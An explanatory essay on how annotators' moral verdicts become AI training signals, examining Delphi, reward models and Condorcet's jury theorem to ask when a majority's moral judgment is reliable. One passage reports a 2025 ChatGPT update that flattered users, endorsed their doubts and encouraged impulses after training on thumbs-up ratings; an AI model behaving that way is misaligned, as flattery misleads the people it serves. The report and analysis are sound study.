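# When aggregated human moral judgments are trustworthy training signals

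## How people's moral verdicts become training signals

AI developers often want a model to respond well to questions about right and wrong. One way to do this is to collect answers from annotators, people who judge examples, for pay or on request, that developers use to train or test models. A developer asks many annotators many ethical questions, and each annotator's answer to a question is a moral verdict. The developer combines the verdicts, usually by keeping the most common answer to each question, and then adjusts the model until its output agrees with the result. The combined verdicts are the training signal, meaning the labels or scores that training pushes a model to match or maximise.

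Photographs are labeled by much the same procedure, and hardly anyone doubts that a picture shows a cat when most annotators say it does. But one can reasonably ask whether a majority's judgment that an act is wrong is correct, and what would make it correct.

### From a question to a label

A developer might send the question "Is it acceptable to read a partner's messages if you suspect an affair?" to five annotators through a crowdwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for small payments. In the instructions, the developer specifies the permitted answers (here "acceptable" or "unacceptable", but not "it depends") and may ask annotators for their own opinion or for what most people around them would think. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with reading the messages, but believes most people around them would disapprove, could honestly answer "acceptable"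 to the first and "unacceptable" to the second.

Three of the five annotators answer "unacceptable" and two answer "acceptable", so the developer stores "unacceptable" as the single answer for that example. This is called the majority label because it is the answer most annotators gave. Developers often leave the three-to-two split out of the training data.

Some mistakes are noise, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button or another takes "partner" to mean a business partner. These errors differ at random from one person or occasion to the next. Some push towards "acceptable" and some towards "unacceptable", so in a large group they tend to cancel. But the wording also presents the situation from the suspicious party's point of view, and doesn't invite readers to imagine being the person whose phone somebody is searching. If that framing draws people towards leniency, and if leniency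 is a mistake here, the result is a shared error, in which many judges go wrong in the same direction. Showing the same sentence to fifty more annotators will not remove this error, but it will make the label look better supported.

### Two uses of the verdicts

The simplest way to use moral verdicts is to train a model to predict them. The model receives a description of a situation, s, and assigns a probability to each possible judgment. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum over all examples of −log p(j | s), where j is the recorded judgment and p(j | s) is the probability the model gave it. If the recorded judgment is "unacceptable" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the loss on that example is about 1.20 (using natural logarithms). Adjusting the model to raise that probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to about 0.51. Over many thousands of examples, these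 adjustments also change the model's answers to questions that nobody labelled, which is the purpose of the training.

The probability p that the model learns to assign to "unacceptable" depends on what the developer stored. If the developer stored only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the model toward certainty. If all five verdicts were stored separately, the loss is −(3 log p + 2 log(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.6, the share of annotators who answered "unacceptable". Neither loss includes a term for whether reading the messages is actually wrong.

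Developers of chatbots also collect comparisons. A user types in the question about the messages, and the chatbot drafts two replies. Reply A advises against reading them and suggests raising the suspicion openly. Reply B says the suspicion justifies reading them and recommends waiting until the phone is unattended. Four of our five annotators prefer A, including one who had called the act acceptable but finds B's practical tip distasteful. Comparisons therefore reflect tone and usefulness as well as moral judgment. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's replies. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. A four-to-one preference corresponds to a score gap of log 4, or about 1.39.

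Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the chatbot. In the procedure that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. When the signal comes from a reward model, no annotator has to see the replies it rates. The preferences of our five people affect those ratings only through the reward model's estimate of what people like them would have chosen.

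In both uses, success in training means agreement with annotators, so a model can succeed and still be wrong. Suppose the majority label is mistaken on 100 of 1,000 test questions. A model that predicts every majority label scores 100% despite giving 100 wrong answers, and it ranks above a model that answers all 1,000 questions correctly, which scores 90%.

### Delphi

The best-known attempt to train a model directly on moral verdicts is Delphi, a system that answers ethical questions typed in ordinary English. A team drawn largely from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released it in 2021, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described it more fully in a 2025 journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They took a language model of 11 billion parameters that already had some training in everyday common sense and trained it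 further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. Delphi answers that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

The team built the 1.7 million entries by merging four existing datasets and using templates to convert them into questions and answers. The largest dataset, Social Chemistry, supplied about 1.5 million entries and consists of short rules of thumb about social life. A rule such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" became one item that Delphi should agree with and, after software changed "kind" to "rude", another that it should disagree with. One person's verdict could therefore produce several entries. Some labels did not come from a vote, because annotators for the dataset Moral Stories wrote short narratives containing a moral and an immoral action,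 and each writer decided which was which. Much of the pooling of judgments happened during training, when the team fitted a single model to everyone's entries together. The annotators were mainly educated white crowdworkers in the United States, as far as the original datasets recorded their backgrounds.

Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on examples held out of training. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, reached 79.5% without being given examples to imitate. Most everyday verdicts seem easy to predict, since training on a thousandth of the data gave 86.9% accuracy on the full test set, compared with 93.2% for training on all of it. The team also had three crowdworkers judge whether each of Delphi's free-text answers to 1,000 examples was plausible, and took the majority vote. Because crowdworkers both labeled the training data and judged the answers,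 a prejudice common to both groups would not have lowered Delphi's score.

Jiang and colleagues release the Norm Bank as a record of what particular participants judged, "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness of those judgements", and they warn that a model trained on such judgments is susceptible to prejudices that crowdworkers share. They describe the whole project as an attempt to predict people's moral judgments, following an approach that the philosopher John Rawls sketched in 1951. They do not consider Delphi fit to guide anyone's daily decisions.

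To look for prejudice shared by the crowd, the Delphi team needed an outside standard, and they used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi erred on 1.3% of the statements overall, but on about 6% of those about socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people. Some of these errors may be accurate description rather than prejudice, since poor people in many places cannot exercise these rights in practice. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. They then trained Delphi further on crowdworkers' corrections to about 78,000 queries from its public demonstration, many of them about race or gender, and the overall error rates fell to 0.7% for the "have" statements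 and 0.1% for the "should have" statements. Since these corrections also came from crowdworkers, at least part of the problem apparently lay in which questions the Norm Bank contained, rather than in what people believed when asked directly.

The 92.8% therefore measures agreement with annotators, while the 1.3% measures disagreement with a standard that the researchers adopted on other grounds. They could not have computed the 1.3% without such a standard.

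Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole enterprise. Some of their complaints concern the data of the 2021 version. Many of the situations came from Reddit, particularly a board where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, and some of the "moral" judgments are not moral at all, such as the medical advice that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. Their main objection would hold even with better data. A model that fit its examples perfectly would at best reproduce the spread of answers from a poll of the same population at the same time. Delphi's developers call it descriptive, but a system that replies "it's wrong" to somebody who is deciding what to do has issued a prescription. This treats the average view as the correct one, and nobody has argued that it is.

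Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, which crowds can be very good at guessing but which anyone can check. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A model that learned from annotators there could pick up the hostility, and its accuracy score would not reveal it. Talat and colleagues add that moral views change through dissent and debate, and that a model that hands down verdicts leaves little room for either. For these reasons, they describe such models as "unsafe at any accuracy".

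There is some tension in this argument. If no moral answer were better or worse than another, the anti-Roma majority could not be wrong, and the example would lose its force. A more defensible claim is that nobody has an independent way to check a moral answer. That leaves open whether majority opinion might still be evidence, strong or weak, of more than what the majority thinks. The objection does establish that a high score for predicting the majority has no bearing on that question.

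### Where human verdicts enter now

The large commercial developers now write down principles for their models' behaviour and use human verdicts alongside these principles in training. Anthropic published a long "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. The company treats this document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and uses Claude to produce training data from it, including rankings of possible responses. According to TDWI (2026), an education company for data professionals, this kind of AI-generated feedback can replace human comparisons. A model writes two responses to a prompt, a separate model judges which of them fits the written principles better, and these ratings train the reward model. In the case of the partner's messages, a model, rather than the five annotators, would choose between reply A and reply B.

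People still contribute to training. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, that crowd workers help to improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. These entries are brief. Anthropic's paragraph on crowd workers, for instance, does not give the number of people who judge each comparison or the rule for settling their disagreements, and both matter a good deal to how far one should trust the outcome.

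OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules (the Model Spec) and liked by users. In April 2025 the company released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage their impulses. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that users can favour agreeable replies. Because this bias runs in one direction, collecting more ratings would not average it out, and training can magnify it.

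Developers can also use human verdicts a step earlier, to change the principles themselves. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to between 5 and 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal reply. A model applying the Model Spec ranked the same replies, and on average people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is a little less reassuring than it looks, because the model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings were not independent of human judgments. Both researchers and an automated procedure turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred some and rejected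 others, but it did not ask the participants whether the proposals expressed what they had meant.

A crowd's ranking had thus become advice to the people who write the rules. This more modest role is consistent with OpenAI's general position. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and presents public feedback as one of several sources of revisions.

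The older problem remains even with written principles, because someone has to use their own sense of right and wrong to choose them, and people's preferences still help determine which replies training rewards. When a developer defers to the majority of those it asked, it infers that the answer most of them gave is probably right, or is at least what informed and fair-minded people would agree on. The Marquis de Condorcet defended this kind of reasoning mathematically in the eighteenth century, in a theorem about juries. But applied to the majorities hostile to Roma people, it leads to a conclusion that Talat and her co-authors rightly reject. Under what conditions is a majority's moral verdict good evidence of what is right, or of what reasonable people would agree on?

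## The jury theorem and the argument for trusting a majority

Condorcet, a mathematician and political reformer, published his theorem in 1785 in an essay that applied probability theory to majority decisions. He wanted to know how to set up a court so that its verdicts would be true. According to Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, he considered the risk of a false conviction acceptable if the probability of a correct verdict was 144,767/144,768, or about 0.999993. The theorem explains how judges who are individually far less reliable than this could reach that standard together. Few people noticed it after his death until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

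### The theorem

The theorem concerns a vote between two answers. It assumes that one of them is correct regardless of the vote, and that every judge has the same competence, a probability p above one half of giving the correct answer. It also assumes that the judges err independently, so knowing whether one judge is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, which rule out ties), and it approaches 1 as the group grows to infinity.

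For an odd number n of judges, the probability of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over every whole number h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here h is the number of judges who answer correctly. Independent probabilities multiply, so p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h) is the probability that one particular set of h judges is right and the rest are wrong. C(n, h), which equals n!/(h!(n − h)!), is the number of ways to choose h judges from n. The sum covers every h that is a majority of n.

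Suppose each judge is right with probability p = 0.6. A majority of three judges is right if all three are, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is 0.648, which is better than one judge alone. Five judges reach 0.683, and 101 judges reach about 0.98. If p is 0.55, it takes a little over 400 judges to reach 0.98.

Going from three judges to five raises the probability of a correct majority from 0.648 to 0.683. The two new judges can change the result only if the first three split two to one and both new judges side with the minority. They overturn a correct majority with probability 0.432 × 0.4², or about 0.069, and a mistaken one with probability 0.288 × 0.6², or about 0.104. The second probability is larger because each new judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and the difference of 0.035 is the group's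 gain.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Each judge is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on the correct answer with probability p, so in a very large group the share of correct answers is almost certain to be close to p. If p is 0.6, the majority is wrong only if that share falls more than ten percentage points below its expected value. The share typically differs from its expected value by about five points among 101 judges, and by only half a point among 10,000.

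When a group's members do worse than chance, the same reasoning shows that its majority is less reliable than a single member. If p is 0.4, the share of correct answers settles near 40% as the group grows, and the majority among 101 judges is right only about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for one judge picked at random. Condorcet's theorem therefore doesn't support trusting the majorities hostile to Roma people that Talat and her co-authors brought up. Where most people share a prejudice, a randomly chosen person is probably wrong on the questions it affects, and asking a thousand such people makes a wrong majority label nearly certain.

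Moral questions often have more than two possible answers. The Stanford entry describes an extension of the theorem that Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 for votes in which the most popular answer wins. Judges need only be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, even if they are right less than half the time. For example, if annotators choose between "required", "permitted" and "forbidden", and each picks the correct answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 30% of the time, the most popular answer in a large enough group will almost certainly be correct, although most members get the question wrong. But if annotators are even slightly more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the correct one, a large enough group will almost certainly choose a wrong answer.

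Few people now accept that a huge crowd would be practically infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that theorems with this conclusion might be read as arguments against their own premises. Later versions use weaker premises, under which even an infinitely large crowd can be wrong.

### What an observed vote shows

The theorem gives the probability of a correct majority before anyone has voted. A developer about to store a label already has the votes and wants to know how likely the winning answer is to be correct. List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, calculates this probability with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

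Suppose h annotators have answered "unacceptable" and a smaller number k have answered "acceptable". If the act is unacceptable, the probability of this vote is C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^k. If the act is acceptable, the h annotators are the ones who erred, and the probability is C(n, h) × (1 − p)^h × p^k. Dividing one by the other leaves

(p/(1 − p))^(h − k).

This ratio measures how strongly the vote supports "unacceptable". Multiplying the prior odds of that answer by the ratio gives the odds after the vote. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the ratio is the odds that the majority is right. The derivation assumes symmetric competence, meaning annotators are as good at recognising an acceptable act as an unacceptable one.

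The exponent h − k is the margin by which the majority leads, in votes. At p = 0.55, each vote of the margin multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A split of 61 to 39 has a margin of 22, so the odds that the majority is right are about 83 to 1, a probability of 0.988. A majority can therefore be strong evidence even when each judge is only slightly better than chance.

Majorities in small panels are much less reliable. If five annotators each have p = 0.6 and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, a three-to-two majority is right with probability 0.6, the same as a single annotator, because its margin is only one vote. The probability rises to 0.77 for a four-to-one vote and 0.88 for a unanimous one. The figure of 0.683 for five judges is an average over these cases, and the three-to-two split is the most common, occurring on about 58% of questions. A developer who records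 only the majority answer treats labels of very different reliability as equally good.

List also calculates the margin needed to reach a given level of confidence. The following figures are from his calculations for a 99% probability that the majority is right.

| Competence p | Margin needed if both answers were equally likely beforehand | Margin needed if the majority's answer had a 1% chance beforehand |
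|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 115 | 230 |
| 0.55 | 23 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 5 |

Competence matters far more here than the size of the panel, and so does how competence is distributed. A single judge with p = 0.9 multiplies the odds of the answer they choose by 9, while five agreeing judges with p = 0.6 multiply them by only about 7.6, so if the single judge disagrees with the five, the single judge is more likely to be right. Counting every vote equally is the best rule when judges are equally competent and the answers are equally likely to begin with, but it can be far from the best in other cases.

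### Why a thin majority should raise doubts

The formula depends only on the margin, so a vote of 511 to 489 also gives odds of 83 to 1. Hardly anyone would be that confident in the majority when a thousand people had split almost evenly.

The arithmetic is correct. The 489 votes on the losing side cancel 489 on the winning side, and the remaining 22 carry the same weight as a 22-vote margin in any other vote. But the model's assumptions also imply a likely range for the result. If 1,000 independent annotators each have a competence of 0.55, about 550 of them should give the correct answer, with a typical deviation of about 16. The correct answer would get 511 votes or fewer less than 1% of the time, and getting only 489 would be even less likely. The formula therefore compares two improbable results, one 83 times as probable as the other. Because both are improbable, the vote is a reason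 to doubt the assumptions. Perhaps competence on this question is really about 0.51, in which case the same vote gives odds of only 2.4 to 1. Perhaps the annotators were not independent, or half of them understood the question differently.

*A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Atkinson and Romeijn, 2009) builds part of this suspicion into the calculation. It starts by treating every value of p between one half and 1 as equally likely, then uses the vote to judge which values are plausible, so a close result counts as a sign that the judges found the question hard. Condorcet's formula ranks a vote of 56 to 44 above a unanimous vote of ten, because its margin is 12 rather than 10. In Atkinson and Romeijn's model, the ten are right with probability 0.9995 and the 56 with probability 0.88. Their formula hardly changes the probability for a 61 to 39 split, which comes out at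 about 0.986, but the probability for 511 to 489 drops to about 0.76, or roughly 3 to 1.

This answer is more believable, but the model still rules out competence below one half and assumes independence. Ten people who share a prejudice would also vote unanimously, and the formula would give them 0.9995 as well. Atkinson and Romeijn acknowledge that a small jury may be unanimous because of groupthink.

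If annotators are better at recognising one answer than the other, a majority can even be evidence for the minority's answer. Björnsson's *Experimental philosophy and moral responsibility* gives an example about free will whose numbers can also be applied to moral labels. Suppose annotators recognise a wrong act as wrong 75% of the time, but recognise an acceptable act as acceptable only 50% of the time, because some acceptable acts sound bad when described in one sentence. Of 100 annotators, 58 answer "wrong". That is closer to the 50 we would expect if the act were acceptable than to the 75 we would expect if it were wrong. Even someone who initially thought the act three times as likely to be wrong as acceptable should end up about 99% sure that it is acceptable.

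### The argument for trusting annotators

Björnsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University, wanted to know whether surveys of ordinary people could support a philosophical position on moral responsibility. He lists five conditions on which the strength of such an appeal to the crowd depends. Applied to a moral question put to annotators, they yield this argument:

1. Before the vote, neither answer is much more likely to be correct than the other.
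2. Annotators' chances of being right are independent of one another.
3. Annotators are better than chance on this particular question.
4. The question has one correct answer, whoever is answering it.
5. A large enough majority gives the same answer.

Therefore, the majority's answer is very probably correct.

Premise 5 is the easiest to test, since anyone who has the votes can count them. But how large a margin is enough depends on competence. If p is 0.6, 99% confidence requires a margin of twelve votes, and even a unanimous panel of five has a margin of only five.

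Premise 1 is mainly a matter of philosophy, because how likely a view seems before a moral vote depends on one's other moral beliefs and the arguments for them. This initial judgment can matter a great deal. Suppose a majority of 61 to 39 endorses a view that one had good reason to think 99 times as likely to be false as true. At p = 0.55, the vote multiplies the odds that the view is true by 83, which still leaves it slightly more likely to be false than true. The Delphi team relied on a firm prior judgment of this kind when they counted disagreement with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an error, rather than putting the rights themselves to a vote.

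Premise 3 is partly philosophical and partly empirical. Measuring p directly would require comparing annotators' verdicts with the correct answers, but if we had those, we would have little reason to ask annotators. Björnsson thinks this difficulty is less serious than it looks. He argues that we can often see that people have the abilities a question calls for, and that we may then presume they do better than chance unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise. That seems right as a starting point, and researchers can look for such reasons, for example a known bias or a common misunderstanding. But the presumption has to hold for the question at hand. Annotators who are right 90% of the time on nine-tenths of a dataset and 20% of the time on the rest have an average competence of 0.83, yet large majorities of them will be wrong about nearly all of that last tenth. The political philosopher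 David Estlund rejects the jury theorem as a basis for democracy because he doubts its assumption of competence.

The votes themselves provide some evidence about p. As Björnsson points out, if a large number of independent judges divide 57 to 43, their average competence is unlikely to be much above 0.57. But judges with an average competence of 0.43 would produce the same division, with the majority wrong.

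Rawls's doubts concerned independence, the second premise. Dietrich and List (2004) illustrate what this premise requires with a thought experiment in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If we knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, we would suspect that the evidence they all saw was misleading, and would expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too. The jurors are then not independent, even though none of them has influenced another, and their majority can be no more reliable than the evidence they share. Annotators who read the same sentence about a partner's messages are in much the same position. Researchers can test for shared influences such as wording, information or upbringing by varying the wording or recruiting different people and measuring how much the verdicts change.

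Majority answers can differ greatly between two versions of a question. Björnsson describes a study in which participants considered a universe where earlier events fully determine everything people do. When asked whether Bill, a man who lives there and kills his family, could be fully morally responsible for it, 72% said yes. When asked whether a person there could be fully morally responsible for their actions, only 14% did. If 100 people had answered each version in those proportions, with an assumed competence of 0.55, Condorcet's formula would give odds of about 6,800 to 1 that Bill can be responsible, and of nearly two million to one that nobody can. Both majorities cannot be right if they were answering about the same universe and meant the same thing by "responsible". In that case, at least one group was unreliable, probably because the wording of its question influenced many people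 in the same direction. If they meant different things, the votes were not about a single question.

That last possibility bears on premise 4. Researchers can check whether annotators understood a question in the same way, for instance by asking them to explain their answers, but they cannot use a survey to find out whether the question, once understood, has a correct answer that does not depend on who is judging. Black, who revived interest in the theorem, dismissed the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections, and many people would say the same about ethics. The theorem cannot settle the matter because it assumes such a standard. If the question about the partner's messages has no correct answer, annotators' competence on it is undefined, because p is the probability of giving the correct answer.

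## What a majority's moral verdict could be right about

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a vote has a correct answer, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that answer need not be a moral fact independent of what people think. A society can also create the correct answer, provided it does so before the vote. For example, people in a town may have made it rude to arrive an hour late for dinner, and a visitor who thinks otherwise is mistaken. Someone who suspects that morality is no more objective than manners can therefore still use the theorem, but has to say what the annotators' verdicts are supposed to match.

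There are four main candidates, and they can give different answers to the same question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat if you could easily eat well without it.

### Four standards of correctness

Moral realism is the view that moral facts are independent of anyone's opinion. If realism is true and eating meat is wrong, then it is wrong even in a country where everybody does it with a clear conscience. To meet this standard, annotators have to be good at moral reasoning. For this question, that includes knowing roughly what animals can feel and how farmers keep them, judging how much the animals' suffering counts against a person's enjoyment, and noticing when their own liking for meat has influenced the answer. The developer should ask them "Is it wrong?" rather than what their neighbours think, which is at most a clue to the answer.

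Conventionalism holds that the correct answer comes from the moral norms a community accepts. Eating meat can then be acceptable in most of Britain and wrong in a strict Jain community without contradiction. On this view, annotators need to know the local norms. A vegan in Manchester should answer that eating meat is "acceptable" even if it horrifies her, because the right question to ask her is whether people there think it wrong. The question should name the community it refers to.

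Majoritarianism is meant for communities whose members hold different values. Under this view, the correct answer is the one that follows from the majority's values, which may not be the answer most people would give. Suppose most people in a town believe it is wrong to cause animals serious suffering for a small pleasure, but few know that their meat comes from farms that cause such suffering. Eating that meat is then wrong by the majority's own values, even though most people would say in a poll that it is acceptable. To answer correctly, annotators have to understand what they value and know the relevant facts. A developer could ask each of them "Is it wrong by your own values?" and count the answers, or ask them to work out what the majority's values imply.

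The last candidate is reasonable consensus, the agreement that informed and fair-minded people would reach. If such people would not agree, the question has no correct answer by this standard. That could easily be true of whether eating meat is wrong, since people who know everything about farming might still disagree about how much an animal's life matters. Annotators need to be informed and fair-minded themselves, or good at predicting what such people would conclude. They would be asked something like "Would people who knew the facts, and had nothing to gain either way, agree that it is wrong?"

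A 70–30 vote for "acceptable" could therefore be right about local norms and wrong about what the majority's values imply, and the question could be one that reasonable people would never settle. Small changes in wording can change which standard applies to a vote. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2020), in a book chapter on jury theorems, illustrate this with Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to remain invites a preference, while asking whether remaining is "better for the UK" invites a judgment that could be mistaken. The actual ballot used "should", which people can reasonably read either way. "Is it wrong?" is also ambiguous, and if half the annotators report their own convictions while the other half report local custom, the total doesn't measure either.

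### What developers have asked

Developers have not always chosen between these standards. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), the largest source of Delphi's training data, crowdworkers read one-sentence situations and wrote rules of thumb such as "It is unacceptable to injure a person." Workers then recorded how good or bad the action in each rule was, what portion of people would probably agree with that judgment, and how much social pressure people feel to do or avoid it.

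Where workers expected nearly everyone to agree, social pressure matched moral judgment. But on more controversial matters, workers judged some acts good or bad while thinking people were free to choose, and judged others morally neutral but subject to strong pressure. The researchers offer these comparisons as illustrations rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible. Social pressure and moral judgment match on punching a stranger, and they are most likely to differ on the questions a developer would most want to put to a vote.

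*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses several standards in ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 scenarios. In one part, a model has to recognise acts clearly wrong by commonsense morality, which the researchers define as the standards most people intuitively accept. In another, workers ranked situations by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the United States. In a third, a claim that somebody deserves something counts as reasonable if an impartial observer could see why an everyday person would make it. The researchers describe the commonsense part as a test of knowledge about what should be, rather than what is. A conventionalist can accept that description, but a realist would object that what most people intuitively accept is itself a fact about what is.

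Hendrycks and colleagues also had several workers relabel each example, threw out scenarios with low agreement, and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. These choices make sense for a test meant to have clear answers, but they remove many of the cases on which the four standards diverge. A model can therefore score well on ETHICS without anyone having determined which standard it has learned.

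These collections are still in use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) draws on both ETHICS and the Norm Bank, the collection behind Delphi. For *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, three or four crowdworkers voted on whether another worker's label suited its example. Some of these labels marked whether an action is morally acceptable. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) is more explicit, with prompts that define a rule of thumb as a "descriptive cultural norm" and ask what portion of people probably agree with it. A model can answer that question correctly even when the norm is bad.

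### A dilemma about legislatures

Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, who use the jury theorem to defend democracy, have suggested that realism, conventionalism or majoritarianism would each do as a standard for political decisions. A critic has replied that none of them will. If realism is true, the argument goes like this:

1. Moral facts do not change from year to year or differ from one country to the next.
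2. If legislators meet the theorem's conditions, their majorities are nearly always right. In a chamber of 600 whose members are each right with probability 0.55, the majority is right more than 99% of the time.
3. Two such chambers voting on the same moral question would therefore disagree less than 2% of the time.
4. Real legislatures disagree much more than that, for example about same-sex marriage, euthanasia and drugs, and majorities in a single country often change their minds.

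So if moral realism is true, actual legislators do not meet the conditions. Either they are no better than chance at recognising moral facts, or some other condition fails.

If convention or the majority's values set the standard instead, competence looks easy to achieve, because legislators can learn what people think from advisers and opinion polls. But a vote is a report on the community's values only if the voter is trying to report them. Some legislators do try. Others vote for what they take to be the national interest, follow their conscience or stay loyal to their party. Their votes may match the community's values by luck, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

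The critic also objects that both standards leave too little room for criticism. If a community's norms or its majority's values condemn same-sex marriage, banning it is correct there by these standards, and a dissenter can object only that the ban misreads those norms or values. The same applies to the majorities hostile to Roma people, whose hostility a conventionalist developer would have to record as the correct label for their communities.

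A realist can reply that democracies are young and are slowly converging on the truth. The spread of same-sex marriage fits this picture, but economic policy swings back and forth with elections, and the critic doubts that the recent convergence on tighter limits to immigration and asylum is progress. That doubt seems only partly right to me, because convergence is some evidence of progress if countries reached the same view separately, but much weaker evidence if they copied one another.

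The other main reply is that the same moral facts can call for different decisions in different circumstances. Eating meat may be acceptable in an Arctic settlement with little else to eat and wrong in a city full of supermarkets. Similarly, a rich country in a slump may be right to increase public spending while a heavily indebted one would be wrong to. The critic accepts such cases but doubts that they explain much. Imagine that British and American legislators moved permanently to each other's countries with their families, got to know their new countries well, and then held each other's seats for some years. If circumstances explained the differences in policy, the newcomers would keep most of the existing laws. The critic expects them to make sweeping changes instead, with the British raising American spending on health care and shortening prison sentences. This prediction is a guess,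 though a believable one.

The argument succeeds against the claim that large legislatures are almost infallible, but it is weaker against more modest claims. Suppose that shared influences within each country limit its legislature to being right 70% of the time, and that these influences are unrelated across countries. Two legislatures would then disagree on 42% of questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), yet each would still be a useful guide. Disagreement also looks more common than it is because legislatures rarely vote on matters that democracies have settled, such as whether to allow slavery.

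Motives are much less of a problem with annotators. They have no party or voters to please, and a developer can tell them which question to answer. If the question is "Do most adults in your country think it wrong to eat meat?", the developer can measure their competence by checking their answers against a good opinion survey. But a developer who has the survey hardly needs the annotators, and both sources measure only what people think.

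On the realist half of the dilemma, telling annotators to report what is really wrong does not make them any better at recognising it. If large groups of annotators in two countries understand a question in the same way and have the same circumstances in mind, their majorities may still give opposite answers. By the realist standard, at least one majority is then mistaken, however large it is, and we cannot tell which from the votes alone.

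### A separate truth for each voter

When annotators answer by their own values, the correct answer can differ from one annotator to another. "Is eating meat wrong by my values?" can have one correct answer for Anna and another for Ben. Condorcet assumed a single correct answer for everyone, but Christian List and Kai Spiekermann, developing an idea of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, allow each voter a separate one. Voters can still be mistaken, because people sometimes misjudge what their own values or interests imply. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the correct answer for the group is the one that is correct for most of its members. Under assumptions much like Condorcet's, the majority in a large group will probably choose that answer.

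Suppose eating meat is wrong by the values of 600 out of 1,000 annotators and acceptable by the values of the other 400. Each annotator has a 0.8 probability of judging correctly what their own values imply. On average, 480 of the 600 and 80 of the 400 will answer "wrong". Mistakes therefore shrink the majority from 600 to 560, but this total typically varies by only about 13 votes, so the majority is very unlikely to disappear. A majority vote of five annotators drawn at random from the same group would produce the correct label only about 61% of the time.

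This works because mistakes are equally common on both sides. Suppose instead that many of the 600 do not know how farmers treat the animals, so they are right only 60% of the time, while the 400 are right 90% of the time. On average, 360 of the 600 and 40 of the 400 answer "wrong", for a total of 400. The majority label is therefore "acceptable", even though every annotator is better than chance and most annotators' own values imply "wrong".

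Counting votes also ignores how much is at stake for each person. The Stanford entry mentions an alternative that adds up how well each option satisfies each individual's standard, so a minority with a lot to lose can outweigh a majority with a mild preference. Because the animals do not vote, neither method gives them direct weight.

The correct answer for the group also depends on who belongs to it. If the developer recruits another 500 vegetarians, "wrong" may become the correct answer about eating meat. This dependence is reasonable when annotators compare chatbot replies for usefulness, since a reply can be useful to one person and useless to another, and a developer may want to serve most users. It is much harder to believe that the wrongness of eating meat depends on whom a developer hired.

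### Rawls and reasonable consensus

Rawls offers a way to define a moral standard that depends neither on mind-independent facts nor on who happens to be voting. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he argued that the objectivity of ethics depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules and decisions, and he proposed one that starts from the judgments of "competent moral judges".

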